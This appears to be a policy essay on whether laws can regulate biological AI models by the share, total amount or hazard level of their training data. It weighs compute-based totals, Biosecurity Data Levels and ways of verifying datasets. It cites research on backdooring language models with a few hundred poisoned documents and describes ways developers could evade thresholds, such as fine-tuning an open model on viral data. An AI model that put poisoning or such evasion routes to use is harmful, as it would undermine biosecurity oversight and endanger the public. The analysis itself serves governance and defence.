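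Some evidence suggests that the pattern holds for real facts. Gu and colleagues tested the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 model families on questions about well-known and obscure subjects, using visits to each subject's Wikipedia page as a rough measure of how often it appears on the web. Larger models knew more obscure facts, and the relationship was again roughly a power law. The sudden jump is less certain to appear in practice, because the biographies were all alike and equally common, whereas a real collection of virology papers mixes famous findings with obscure ones. Different facts would cross the threshold at different shares, so the model's overall knowledge would probably rise more gradually.

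### Repetition, timing and absolute numbers

Share only roughly measures how often each fact appears relative to everything else, which is what affects recall. Gu and colleagues trained a model with 410 million parameters on a mix in which 1.28 million biographies made up 20% of the data, and it recalled 0.4% of the facts. When they kept only half of the biographies but repeated them more often, so that the share stayed at 20%, recall rose to 37.5%. With 56% of the biographies it was 39.8%, but with 62.5% it fell to 1.2% because each biography again appeared too rarely.

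Biographies made up the same share of the data in all these runs, and each run processed the same number of biography tokens. A regulator who counted distinct records would have thought the model trained on half the biographies was less worrying, even though it had learned far more.

The way facts are worded also affects how many of them a model learns. In an experiment with real biographies from Wikipedia, the researchers added short versions of the same facts, written like database entries, and kept the combined share of the training data at 10%. When these short versions came to 30% as many tokens as the original texts, the model learned about 20 times as many facts. Developers who rewrite scientific data to make it easier to learn, as the Shanghai team did for Intern-S1-Pro, may therefore increase how much a model learns without adding new information.

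In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect of dilution in larger models and with more varied texts. They inserted the same book passages, biographies and test questions into training sets of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, making up 0.08% of the smaller set and 0.016% of the larger. Models with 8 billion parameters memorised the inserted text less well in the larger set, even though they had seen each item the same number of times. These models also needed fewer repetitions than models with 1 billion parameters, as Gu and colleagues' theory would predict.

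Even at a dilution of 0.08%, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller set could supply missing personal details with close to 100% accuracy after 16 repetitions, if the question included enough of the rest of the biography. On some test questions, a single copy in the training data improved the score.

Timing also mattered. When Wei and colleagues inserted the texts only during the first quarter of training, a model with 1 billion parameters had forgotten them by the end. When they inserted the same texts during the last quarter, the model remembered more than when they spread them over the whole run. A token count for the whole run, whether a share or a total, would miss this difference. Regulators therefore have a reason to pay special attention to the later stages of training, when developers usually add specialised data.

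#### Evidence for absolute numbers

The most direct evidence that the absolute number of documents matters comes from research on deliberate sabotage. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that about 250 malicious documents were enough to implant a simple unwanted behaviour in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens.

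Differences in model size explain much of the apparent conflict between this result and the finding that share matters. The researchers gave larger models proportionally more data. The 13-billion-parameter model was about 22 times as large as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up about a 22nd of the share they had in the smallest model's data. By the exponent Gu and colleagues measured, a model 22 times as large needs only about a 35th of the share. A fixed number of documents should therefore be enough at every size, which is what the poisoning experiments found.

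This explanation is incomplete. For models of a fixed size, the researchers also varied the amount of clean data by a factor of four, and the number of documents needed stayed about the same, although Gu and colleagues' theory predicts that it should have risen. Learning one fixed reaction from 250 documents is very different from learning virology, which may explain the discrepancy, since the reaction takes up very little of a model's capacity and competes with little else in the data. Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviours.

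Still, both lines of research suggest that a fixed total amount of hazardous data is a more stable basis for a rule than a fixed share, as long as developers increase model size and data together. The share needed then falls about as fast as the dataset grows, or faster, so the amount needed stays roughly constant or declines. But if a developer trains a small model on a huge quantity of web text, a rule based on the total could cover a model that lacks the hazardous capability.

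#### Learning a rule from a few examples

The biographies are hard to learn because facts about one invented person don't help a model predict another's birthplace. Skills that follow a general rule can take much less data. Gu and colleagues trained a 70-million-parameter model to pick the largest of 30 numbers. The examples made up less than 0.01% of the training tokens and included fewer than 3,500 distinct lists, out of about 10^60 possible lists. The model got 60% of new lists right, so it must have learned something like the procedure.

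GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, is an older example. Its training documents were in English, but some contained a French phrase or quotation. Rathi and Radford recall that these were enough for the model to learn some basic French.

If a hazardous ability resembles a list of separate facts, a developer can keep a model from learning it by making those facts rare in the training data. If it resembles a rule, a tiny amount of data may be enough to teach it, and any threshold high enough to be practical would miss that amount. Expertise in biology presumably involves both. No experiment has yet shown how much of the knowledge relevant to misuse falls into each category.

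### Learning from harmless data

A rule on hazardous data works only if models need it to become hazardous. Even if they do, the National Academies doubt that anyone can identify the dangerous data points in advance, because researchers can rarely tell which features of the training data led a neural network to a given prediction. The removal experiments partly support this view, since researchers weakened the models by excluding broad categories, such as all viral proteins or every document with two suspicious terms, and nobody removed only a few dangerous data points.

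Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge a problem with their proposal. They assume that the most worrying data are experimental measurements of what viruses do, such as how a mutation changes a virus's ability to evade antibodies. They reason that cells and organisms are too complex and noisy for a model to predict these effects from genetic sequences alone. But several models already predict viral fitness using only sequences. If large models can infer enough from plentiful sequence data, restricting the scarcer experimental data would achieve less than they expect, and they say they would have to revise the proposal.

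Similar caution applies to language models. After the strongest filter, O'Brien and colleagues' model still answered 35% of the ordinary multiple-choice questions correctly, ten points above chance. Some of that margin may come from hazardous text the filter missed, though the keyword list caught 98% of hazardous documents in tests. Some may be clever guessing, and the rest may be inference from ordinary biology. The model scored 24%, about chance, on a different selection of questions from the same benchmark, which required it to judge each answer without seeing the others. This suggests that the margin came more from guessing than from inference, at least for a model of this size, though the two selections may have differed in difficulty.

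When the researchers gave the filtered models a scientific abstract that contained the answer, the models could still use it well. A model that can search the web could therefore make up for some of what its training data lacked. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person with the same search engine could find the information without a model, so the extra help may be limited. The model would help more if the information were hard to understand rather than hard to find.

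Some researchers suspect that removing data works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small set of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. A model can write insults even if it has read few or none. Earlier attempts to make models safer by removing toxic text had mixed results, and some of the filtered models were easier to manipulate.

Other results suggest that generalisation has been limited so far. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, models that had memorised some questions from a test were rarely better at the remaining questions and were sometimes worse. The protein model xTrimoPGLM-100B did much worse on proteins unlike those in its training data. Training Evo 2 on bacteria, plants, animals and the remaining viruses did not make up for the viruses missing from its training data.

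But apart from the two biological models, all of these experiments used models that are small by current standards. Training one of O'Brien and colleagues' models took about 1/30,000 of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-6 Astra. Larger models learn rarer facts and need fewer examples, and they may also infer more from harmless data. A rule on the kind of data is therefore better supported for small and specialised models than for the largest general-purpose ones, for which a lack of hazardous training data would be weaker evidence of safety.

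## Thresholds on the total amount of sensitive data

A regulator could close the dilution gap by counting only the biological data a model learned from, however much other data the developer mixed in. Encode Justice, a youth organisation, suggested this in its 2024 *Comment on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* to the Commerce Department. The department had deferred biological models to a separate survey, but Encode Justice wanted it to define "primarily" before going further.

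Its example compares a model whose training data is 60% biological with one whose training data is 40% biological but twice as large in total. If the first model trains on 1 trillion tokens, 600 billion of them biological, the second trains on 2 trillion, 800 billion of them biological. If "primarily" means more than half, the rule covers only the first model, even though the second trains on more biological data. The second model trains on more biological data whenever its dataset is more than one and a half times as large as the first's.

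Encode Justice offered two remedies, a clear percentage of biological data or a fixed total amount, and called both imperfect. A model trained on more biological data could still fall below a percentage threshold if that data made up a smaller share of its training set, while small models with a high share might be unduly burdened. A fixed total might give more consistent results, but it would be "highly susceptible to advances in model architecture", presumably because a better design can learn more from the same data.

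The use of a percentage is the more serious of the two weaknesses, because it causes the problem in the example. A clear number would tell developers whether the rule covers their models, but a lower percentage would still exempt some models trained on more biological data than models it covers. At 30%, the rule would cover a model trained on 310 billion biological tokens out of 1 trillion and exempt one trained on 870 billion out of 3 trillion.

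Trump revoked the executive order before the department had finalised its rule, so the department never officially responded to the suggestion. *AI and Biosecurity* proposes nearly the same thing for the largest models. It refers to "very large quantities" of biological data, which is a total rather than a share, but gives no figure.

### Two ways to measure the total

Let s be the share of the tokens processed in training that come from the sensitive domain. A law could set its threshold on the number of sensitive tokens,

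D_bio = s × D

or on the compute the developer spent on them,

C_bio = s × C = 6N × D_bio

Adding unrelated text changes neither figure. In the earlier example, a model with 100 billion parameters processed 2 trillion protein tokens. When its developer added a trillion tokens of conversation, the proteins' share fell from 63% to 48% and the model was no longer "primarily" biological, but C_bio stayed at 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

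D_bio and C_bio treat model size differently. ESM2-15B and xTrimoPGLM-100B both processed about 1 trillion protein tokens, so a threshold on D_bio could not distinguish them. C_bio is nearly seven times as high for xTrimoPGLM, which also did better on most benchmarks, and this seems to favour C_bio. However, C_bio may give size too much weight. The experiments with invented biographies suggested that the amount of data needed stays roughly constant when developers scale models and datasets together, which is consistent with a fixed threshold on D_bio. A model ten times as large, trained on ten times as much data, takes a hundred times the compute, so with a fixed threshold on C_bio, the share of sensitive data needed to reach it would fall a hundredfold. In the experiments, the share needed fell about fourteenfold. Nobody has repeated the experiments with biological sequences, so this is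 only a reason to suspect that C_bio exaggerates how much biology the largest models have learned.

Specialised models give another reason for doubt. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* suggests that data limits them more than compute does, and GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* leaves open whether compute is a good proxy for the risk of such tools. That question applies to a threshold on C_bio but mostly not to one on D_bio.

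C_bio is practical because it is measured in FLOP, the unit legislators already use for thresholds. They can compare it directly with the executive order's 10^23 and Treasury's 10^24, and developers who know their total compute need only s to calculate it.

### Where to set the line

Epoch AI describes a hypothetical language model trained with 10^25 FLOP on a mixture that is 14% proteins, so its training uses 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP on biology. That is 14 times the order's old threshold of 10^23 FLOP. An aggregate threshold of 10^23 FLOP would therefore cover this model, which the order's wording exempted.

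The threshold would also cover many other models. A model trained with C FLOP reaches it once biological data makes up at least 10^23 / C of its training data, so the required share falls as compute grows. The share is 10% at 10^24 FLOP, 1% at 10^25, and 0.1% at 10^26. For GPT-6 Astra, with an estimated 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, about one token in 9,400 would be enough.

Whether ordinary training data contains that much biology depends on the definition. Web pages contain few raw protein sequences, so if only sequences count, a developer who adds none might stay below the threshold. If text about biology also counts, almost no large model would. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, even a filter that removed only documents it classified as probably hazardous removed 0.94% of all documents. If the proportion of tokens is the same, training a model with 10^25 FLOP on such data would use about 9 × 10^22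 FLOP on those documents alone, and training with slightly more compute would cross the threshold.

The number of such models is growing quickly. The median forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) is that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 will exceed 10^26. These forecasts are very uncertain. Erben and colleagues gave a range of 25 to 2,007 models above 10^25 for dates between August 2025 and August 2026. They think compute thresholds work best when they cover only the ten or twenty most advanced models, and they recommended raising the European threshold to 10^26 because 10^25 would cover too many. An aggregate threshold of 10^23 would instead increase the number of models covered.

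As with any low threshold, the burden depends on the duties attached. Many of these developers already have to notify the European Commission, so adding a line about biological data would be little extra work. A separate biosecurity evaluation for each of 165 models would be far more work, and most of those models would probably be on the list because of their size.

Raising the threshold reduces the burden but exempts specialised models first. At 10^24 FLOP, it would no longer cover xTrimoPGLM. At 10^25, it would cover no biological model with a published compute figure, because the largest, Evo 2, took about 2 × 10^24. It would not cover Epoch AI's 14% model either, but it would still cover a general-purpose model trained with 10^26 FLOP if 10% of the training data were biological.

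Small models would escape even the low line. Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 1 billion parameters on all the viral proteins in UniProtKB, which come to about 1 billion tokens, and runs through them five times. Its C_bio is

6 × 10^9 × 5 × 10^9 = 3 × 10^19 FLOP

which is more than three thousand times below 10^23.

The table applies three simple tests to this model and five others. It uses 10^23 for both total compute and C_bio, and counts only biological sequences.

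| Model | Total compute above 10^23? | Biological share above 50%? | C_bio above 10^23? | Estimated inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viral-protein model (hypothetical) | no (3 × 10^19) | yes (100%) | no (3 × 10^19) | everything is assumed |
| ESM2-15B | no (9 × 10^22) | yes (100%) | no (9 × 10^22) | compute, from 6ND |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | yes (6 × 10^23) | yes (100%) | yes (6 × 10^23) | compute, from 6ND |
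| Evo 2 | yes (2 × 10^24) | yes (100%) | yes (2 × 10^24) | compute, from rounded figures |
| Galactica-120B | yes (3 × 10^23) | no (0.7%) | no (2 × 10^21) | compute, from 6ND; share |
| Epoch AI's mixed model (hypothetical) | yes (10^25) | no (14%) | yes (1.4 × 10^24) | everything is assumed |

The executive order covered a model only if it met both the compute test and the share test. Switching to the aggregate test changes the result only for Epoch AI's mixed model, which is now covered even though other training data dilutes its sensitive data. The aggregate test leaves out Galactica, which a plain compute threshold of 10^23 would cover despite its tiny share of sequences. But it still does not cover the viral-protein model.

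ESM2-15B is close enough to the 10^23 threshold that the choice of estimation method could change which side it falls on. Erben and colleagues note that estimates based on parameters and on hardware can differ by a factor of two, and doubling the estimate for ESM2-15B would put it above the threshold.

Any threshold on total sensitive data would also need regular revision, because better model designs learn more from the same data. Encode Justice suggests revising thresholds twice a year, and Erben and colleagues recommend reviewing them as often. Heim and Koessler thought the Commerce Department should check its thresholds at least every couple of months. A threshold on total data faces the same conflict as a compute threshold. More efficient learning is a reason to lower it, but more general-purpose models exceed it as they grow, which is a reason to raise it.

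### What to count

Chips do the same arithmetic whatever the data, so records of how many chips a developer used and for how long can confirm C but not s. In their provisional ranking of possible metrics, Heim and Koessler rate the amount and quality of training data as no better a guide to risk than compute, harder to measure, and somewhat harder to verify.

Developers also rarely publish s. Shanghai AI Laboratory reports that *Intern-S1* was trained on more than 2.5 trillion scientific tokens, but a regulator would need to know how many of them concerned biology. By the 6ND formula, that stage of training took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP for 5 trillion tokens. C_bio would therefore reach 10^23 if an eighth of all the tokens, or about a quarter of the scientific ones, were biological. That share seems possible if biology papers count as biological data, but unlikely if only sequences do.

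Galactica's C_bio depends heavily on which data count. Sequence databases supplied 0.7% of its data, which gives a C_bio of about 2 × 10^21. Adding biomedical papers and abstracts raises it to about 9 × 10^22, just below the threshold. Even 0.7% is an overestimate if only sequences count. Taylor and colleagues stored each UniProt protein in a document with its description, functions and citations, and sometimes rewrote the description as a question and answer. At an average of 200 letters each, the sequences of their 552,000 proteins would account for less than a fifth of the 600 million UniProt tokens.

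#### Tokens and letters

Packing several letters into each token lowers the total as well as the share. At four letters per token, the C_bio of the 100-billion-parameter model above would drop from 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP to 3 × 10^23, below a threshold of 10^24. The model really would use less compute, but it would still be trained on all the same proteins.

A regulator could avoid this by counting letters, which do not depend on the tokeniser. But a cell uses three letters of DNA to specify one amino acid, so a developer who trains on the gene for a protein of 200 amino acids would report 600 letters, while one who trains on the protein itself would report 200. Many models learn from both DNA and proteins. More than 95% of the entries in UniProtKB are translations of DNA sequences held in other databases, so a developer who combined them would often count the same gene twice, once as DNA and once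 as protein. A law could set separate limits for DNA, RNA and proteins, but it would then need a way to add up the data of a model trained on all three.

#### Repeats and duplicates

A limit on D_bio could also count only the distinct tokens in the dataset, which would cut the total for xTrimoPGLM to a fifth. C_bio always depends on the number of tokens processed, because every pass over the data uses compute.

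Further passes over the same data do teach a model something, but probably with diminishing returns. At every model size, Galactica's error on text it had not trained on kept falling through four passes. At the start of the fifth, the largest version began to overfit, fitting its training data at the expense of new text, and Taylor and colleagues stopped there. The European Commission's guidelines include a language model that went through its data 164 times. C_bio would count every one of those passes in full, even if the later ones added little. Repetition would add nothing to a count of distinct tokens, although the biography experiments showed that a model may learn a fact only after seeing it often enough. Neither count is exactly right, but counting processed tokens at least errs on the side of covering a model.

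Counting distinct data also requires deciding what counts as a duplicate. Exact copies are easy to find, and Epoch AI's estimate of 7 billion known proteins already allows for the overlap between databases. Near-copies are a bigger problem because developers group similar sequences and keep one from each group, so the number that remains depends on the similarity cutoff they choose. Taylor and colleagues removed identical stretches of 100 bytes or more from most of their data. If a law used that rule for proteins, two versions of a protein that differed at least once in every hundred letters would count as separate data.

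It might be wrong to discard nearly identical genomes when the data comes from viruses. Researchers who track a virus through an epidemic collect many such genomes, and a model needs the small differences between them to predict the effects of mutations. A regulator who left them out of the total would undercount some of the most relevant data. But if they were all included, a model trained on only one virus could have a large total.

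#### Synthetic data

Much biological data now comes from AI models. The databases ESMAtlas and AlphaFoldDB hold nearly a billion predicted protein structures, over 4,600 times as many as the experimental ones in the Protein Data Bank. If a law counted structures as well as sequences, a developer could cross the threshold with predictions that add little to what the predicting model had already learned.

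Adding synthetic text to a dataset does not lower its total amount of sensitive data, but a developer could still evade the rule by replacing the sensitive data with synthetic text. For example, a developer could use a biological model to write English descriptions of millions of proteins, then train a language model on them. The language model could learn from the descriptions while its sequence total stayed at zero.

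A law could try to trace this knowledge back to the biological model by counting the compute used to write the descriptions. Erben and colleagues advise against counting this compute when other developers could reuse the synthetic data. A developer may keep the best of ten generated answers or the best of a hundred, so the same sentence can take very different amounts of compute to produce. One dataset they mention drew on 17 models, many with undisclosed compute. They would count only the compute used to train the new model on the data. This rule is workable for C_bio as long as the regulator counts English text about proteins as biological data.

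#### Data that somebody else adds

Many biological models are adapted from a model that another group built. If each group reports only the data it added, developers could divide a large training run between several companies so that none would reach the threshold. The obvious solution is to count a model's existing C_bio toward the total for any model adapted from it.

Like a threshold on total compute, a threshold on the total amount of sensitive data can give a small laboratory a large legal duty. ESM2-15B is about 10^22 FLOP short of the threshold, so whoever trained it on another 110 billion protein tokens would exceed it, having contributed only a tenth of the total compute. Merging models raises the same difficulty. Under the counting rules that Erben and colleagues propose, a developer who merges separately trained models adds up their compute, counting any shared base once. Merging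 two protein models that each have a C_bio of 6 × 10^22 and share no base would therefore exceed 10^23 without further training.

Passing on the total still misses the most important change, which is fine-tuning a published model on data its developers left out. The developers of Evo, the predecessor of Evo 2, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes from its training data and then published the model. *AI and Biosecurity* reports that within weeks, other scientists had fine-tuned it on viruses that infect humans. They used a benign family of viruses, but anyone with the model could have chosen another.

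Suppose someone further trained Evo 2 on a billion letters of viral DNA. One pass would take about 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 0.01% of the compute the Arc Institute had already used. This is far below any plausible threshold if the regulator counts only the additional training. If the regulator also counts the original training, the total was already above 10^23 FLOP before the viral data was added. Either way, the regulator would get the same answer with or without the viral data.

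### Whether a total can single out dangerous biology

Counting problems can be fixed, if clumsily, but the Evo example shows a problem that better counting would not fix. Nearly all biological data is harmless, so a total for "biology" mostly counts data from plants, bacteria and animals. Only about 2% of UniProtKB entries are viral, so a developer who deleted them all would barely change the total.

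A narrower threshold could count only the compute used on viral data, but it could be no higher than 3 × 10^19 FLOP if it were to cover the small hypothetical model trained on every viral protein in UniProtKB. A general-purpose model trained with 10^25 FLOP would cross that threshold if three in every million of its training tokens were viral. Nearly every developer of a large model would have to search trillions of tokens for a few million viral ones, and a handful of databases or papers could determine whether the model crossed the threshold. A threshold on the number of viral tokens would work better because it doesn't depend on model size. Set at 1 billion tokens, it would cover the small model and exempt a language model trained on only a few million viral tokens. However, it would treat a billion tokens from harmless plant viruses the same as a billion from viruses that infect people.

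Some of the most sensitive data is also scarce. *AI and Biosecurity* gives the example of new data linking the genes of viruses to traits that would let them spread in a pandemic. Such a dataset might hold thousands of measurements, while a protein database holds hundreds of millions of sequences, so any threshold high enough to exempt ordinary research would miss it. Heim and Koessler add that, in general, good data can compensate for a small quantity and nobody has an objective way to measure quality.

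Encode Justice acknowledged part of this in the same comment, warning that models trained narrowly on biology with far less compute than the proposed thresholds could be as dangerous as the largest general-purpose models, or more so. As evidence, it cited a 2022 news report about an AI system that suggested 40,000 possible chemical weapons in six hours. The suggested weapons were small molecules, so the system's total would have been zero under a threshold on biological sequence data.

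## Rules on the kind of data, and ways to check it

A few thousand measurements of how viruses behave may matter more than a billion letters of plant DNA, yet they would hardly change the share or total amount of biological data in a model's training set. A data-type rule avoids this problem because it depends on the kinds of data a developer used, however small the amount. To apply such a rule, a regulator needs a list that grades data by hazard and a way to find out what a developer's training data contained.

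### Biosecurity Data Levels

In February 2026, Bloomfield and colleagues proposed the Biosecurity Data Level (BDL) framework, which sorts biological data into five levels according to how much each kind is likely to help a model gain dangerous capabilities. More than 100 researchers had already endorsed data controls at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on the safety of genetic engineering.

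| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Main control on access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | anything not covered below | none, or optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | general patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | managed access, with logs of who used what |
| BDL-2 | traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | proof of the user's identity |
| BDL-3 | traits of viruses that infect people | approval of the intended use |
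| BDL-4 | changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous | screening in advance |

The vast majority of biological data would be at BDL-0 and stay open. For data at BDL-3 and above, scientists would work in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system that holds the data. They would send their code to the system instead of downloading the data, and only results that passed a check could leave. Health researchers in England already use one called OpenSAFELY, but the existing examples don't include large AI training runs.

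Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board of experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The board would write rules specifying the virus families, traits and quantities of data at each level. Scientists would classify a planned dataset before collecting it, and an institutional or regional committee would review the classification by a fixed deadline. The board itself would review the most worrying kinds of experiment, and scientists could appeal to an independent body.

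These details respond to problems with earlier oversight of American research. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of basic research, has run much of that oversight. Its committees can take months to decide who may see genetic data, and many of its rules apply only to scientists who receive government money. The board's rules would also cover companies. They would apply only to newly created data, and Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak.

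The framework depends on two assumptions that Bloomfield and colleagues say need testing. The first is that a model needs data closely related to a capability to acquire it. The second is that measurements of what viruses do are more dangerous than sequences alone, which is why the framework puts such measurements at higher levels. The experiments with ESM3 and Evo 2 support the first assumption, but they only compared training with and without viral sequences, which is roughly the boundary between BDL-0 and BDL-1, so they provide no evidence that data at BDL-4 makes a model more dangerous than data at BDL-2.

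The wording of the four restricted levels also needs work. Each covers data "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model certain things. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise the same phrase in existing US policy on dangerous research because it is vague and non-experts have to apply it. They expect the board to replace their own wording with objective definitions.

### Using the levels to choose models

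The framework controls access to data, but it also includes some rules for models. Bloomfield and colleagues would not let anyone take a model's parameters out of a trusted research environment if the model's training data included highly hazardous material. For other models, they suggest requiring safety evaluations before the parameters leave. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, presents a version of the framework. The top level of that version includes strict control over any resulting models, according to the Belfer Center (2026), a research centre at Harvard.

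A law could go further and require developers to notify a regulator whenever they train a model on data at or above a certain level, wherever the data came from. The table applies this idea to some of the models discussed earlier. The levels are estimates based on Bloomfield and colleagues' descriptions.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Highest level in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 as released | 2 × 10^24 | BDL-0, if its developers excluded everything they meant to |
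| Evo 2, further trained on a billion letters of DNA from human viruses | 2 × 10^24 | at least BDL-1 |
| Small model trained on the viral proteins in UniProtKB | 3 × 10^19 | at least BDL-1 |
| Epoch AI's hypothetical mixed model (14% proteins) | 10^25 | at least BDL-1 |
| Model trained only on plant proteins | 10^24 | BDL-0 |
| Language model trained only on virology papers | 10^24 | unclear |

The first two rows show the main advantage of a data-type rule. Only the kind of data distinguishes the two versions of Evo 2. The rule would also cover the small viral-protein model and exempt the plant model.

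Deciding where to set the trigger is harder. A trigger at BDL-1 would cover almost any protein model trained on the main public databases, since these include viral proteins. That could mean hundreds of university models, so a regulator could probably not reasonably require more than a short notification. A trigger at BDL-3 would cover far fewer models. Epoch AI found 38 models that had used the influenza and coronavirus database GISAID, and the trigger might cover only those whose developers combined the sequences with measurements of what the viruses do.

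General-purpose models are difficult to fit into this scheme. Bloomfield and colleagues list sequences, structures and measurements, but do not mention papers that describe the same findings in English. If papers counted, nearly every large language model would reach a high level, because its training data would include some virology. The board could set a minimum quantity for each level to exclude models whose training data happened to include a few relevant records. This would bring back a threshold on the total amount of data, but for a much narrower category than "biology".

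### The wider case for regulating datasets

In *Data-Centric AI Governance*, Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024) argue that regulators should pay attention to data for every kind of hazard. They say the risk comes from combining a model with particular data and a particular use, rather than from the model alone. As an extreme example, they suggest that a model with trillions of parameters trained only on Shakespeare might never be able to reason about chemical weapons.

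They also point to small models that beat large ones at narrow tasks. On a test in which models outline the object in a picture that a phrase describes, UniLSeg, with 170 million parameters, scored 81.7, while Google's PaliGemma, with 3 billion, scored 73.4. This is good evidence against using size to measure specialised skill, but weaker evidence for using data instead, because the two models also differed in design.

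Gupta and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can produce harmful information. In retrieval, it reproduces something from its training data. In derivation, it combines harmless pieces into something new, as a student might use a physics textbook and a chemistry textbook to build a toy rocket. A data-type rule works well against retrieval, because a model can't reproduce a record that wasn't in its training data, but less well against derivation, because each piece of data may be at BDL-0.

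Gupta and colleagues also warn that adding ordinary data does not make a small amount of harmful data safe, because large models can memorise rare items. Gu and colleagues later found that diluting facts in other data can stop small models from learning them, so the warning applies best to the large models that Gupta and colleagues had in mind.

One advantage of regulating training data is that legislators could extend existing laws to AI training instead of inventing new categories of model. Governments already regulate some kinds of data, such as personal information, classified material and images of child abuse. There is less existing law to extend in biology. The Belfer Center points out that US law classifies certain information about nuclear weapons from the moment someone creates it, but that no similar rule exists for the information that biological AI tools produce.

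Gupta and colleagues say they would need to revisit their argument if models learned to reason without memorising any data, or if developers could shrink a dataset to very few examples without losing what it teaches. Distillation already causes a related problem, because a student model could learn from a teacher trained on BDL-3 data without itself processing the original records. A data-type rule would have to count the teacher's output as data of the same level, at least when it concerns the same subject.

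Some later proposals follow the same approach. The Belfer Center found that the US government had no general framework for judging the risks of biological training data. In August 2026, the center recommended national risk levels for datasets, a central office to oversee them, and a law requiring frontier model developers to disclose which categories of biological data they used. The office's standards would also cover synthetic data.

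### Objections to data controls

#### The cost to science

Controls on virus data could slow work on vaccines and treatments. Biological data is already scarce compared with the text available to language models, according to *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (Rivera, 2025), a report for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), an American research organisation. Restrictions could also be unfair, because well-funded laboratories could produce their own data or obtain privileged access, while others would have to go without the data.

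*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?*, a blog post from March 2026, gives the best example of the harm these controls could do. It argues that much of the early research on the virus might have been classified as BDL-3 or BDL-4. Scientists shared the first genome on 10 January 2020, and companies were choosing vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. An exception for outbreaks would have required a panel to recognise the emergency during those weeks, perhaps before the panel had ever met.

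This is a serious objection to restricting access, but a much weaker objection to using the levels to trigger oversight of models. Under such a trigger, scientists in 2020 could have kept sharing data freely, and only the developers of AI models trained on it would have had to notify anyone. Notification could still be a nuisance for a university laboratory in an emergency, but the regulator could accept it after the work had begun.

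Rivera still recommends access controls for a small amount of sensitive data and praises the NIH's All of Us programme, which holds genetic and medical records. Researchers complete the programme's training and identity checks once and can then start new projects without applying again. A later EBRC memo, Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, proposes managed access partly to bring together American data now scattered among separate systems.

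#### Data that is already public

Most databases of sequences and protein structures are public, and governments can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, so Bloomfield and colleagues limit their proposal to new data. They expect the proposal to help because biological measurements are expensive and require expertise, while computing power and software are widely available. This expectation assumes that public sequences are not enough on their own.

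A trigger for model oversight could also apply to public data, because it would regulate what developers do with the data instead of who can obtain it. But someone would have to classify the existing databases, which hold hundreds of millions of records. It is also unclear how much data belongs on the list. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on biosecurity, says it is an open question whether controls can focus on human pathogens or must cover broader sets of biological data.

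#### Open-weight models

Many developers of biological models publish the parameters, or "weights", so anyone can train the models further. Rivera concludes that filtering hazardous data out of the original training set is "a much less effective" safeguard than access control, especially for open-weight models. The main example is Evo, which was later fine-tuned on viral data.

Newer evidence supports this judgement. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) trained protein models of up to 3 billion parameters on data that excluded viral proteins. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that this made the models worse at viral proteins but not at others. But AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) concludes that this protection may not survive fine-tuning. The effect of filtering seems to last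 longer in language models, judging by O'Brien and colleagues' results.

A model's level can therefore change after release. A developer may truthfully report that a model was trained on nothing above BDL-0, and someone else may add BDL-1 data the following week. The duty to notify would have to apply to whoever adds the data, but someone planning an attack would ignore it. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that access controls can help, since open-weight models are less worrying if the data needed to make them dangerous is hard to obtain. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends several layers of protection because no single one is sufficient. It notes that biological models can't recognize a user's intent or refuse a request, so most of the protection has to come from controls outside the model.

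#### Danger without dangerous data

Some tools may be risky even though their training data is not. Rivera compares AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and took 1.38 × 10^23 FLOP to train, with RFdiffusion, which designs new proteins and took 2.14 × 10^20. Rivera says RFdiffusion could be the more hazardous of the two, though it used about 1/640 of the compute. This is an argument against compute thresholds, but it also poses a difficulty for data-type rules, because RFdiffusion learned from ordinary protein structures, most of which would be at BDL-0. Its potential hazard comes from the task its developers trained it to do.

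### How a regulator could check

A regulator can use chip records and cloud bills to confirm how much compute a training run used, but not what kind of data it used. To check the data, the regulator needs the developer's cooperation, the dataset or the finished model.

| Evidence | Use for checking compute | Use for checking composition |
|---|---|---|
| Chip records and cloud bills | confirm the approximate total | almost none |
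| Developer's documents | give a figure to compare with the bills | name the sources, unless the developer leaves some out |
| Audit of the dataset | confirms its size | measures shares, if the auditor sees the real data |
| Tests on the trained model | very rough | can suggest that a kind of data was present or absent |
| Cryptographic training records | confirm the length of the run | link the model to a particular dataset |

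Compute records can reveal undeclared training data only if there is a lot of it. If a developer declares 10 trillion tokens, the expected compute can be calculated from C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Much higher actual compute would suggest undeclared data. But the European Commission accepts compute estimates within 30%, which here equals 3 trillion tokens. All the viral proteins in UniProtKB come to about 1 billion tokens, or 1/3,000 of that margin.

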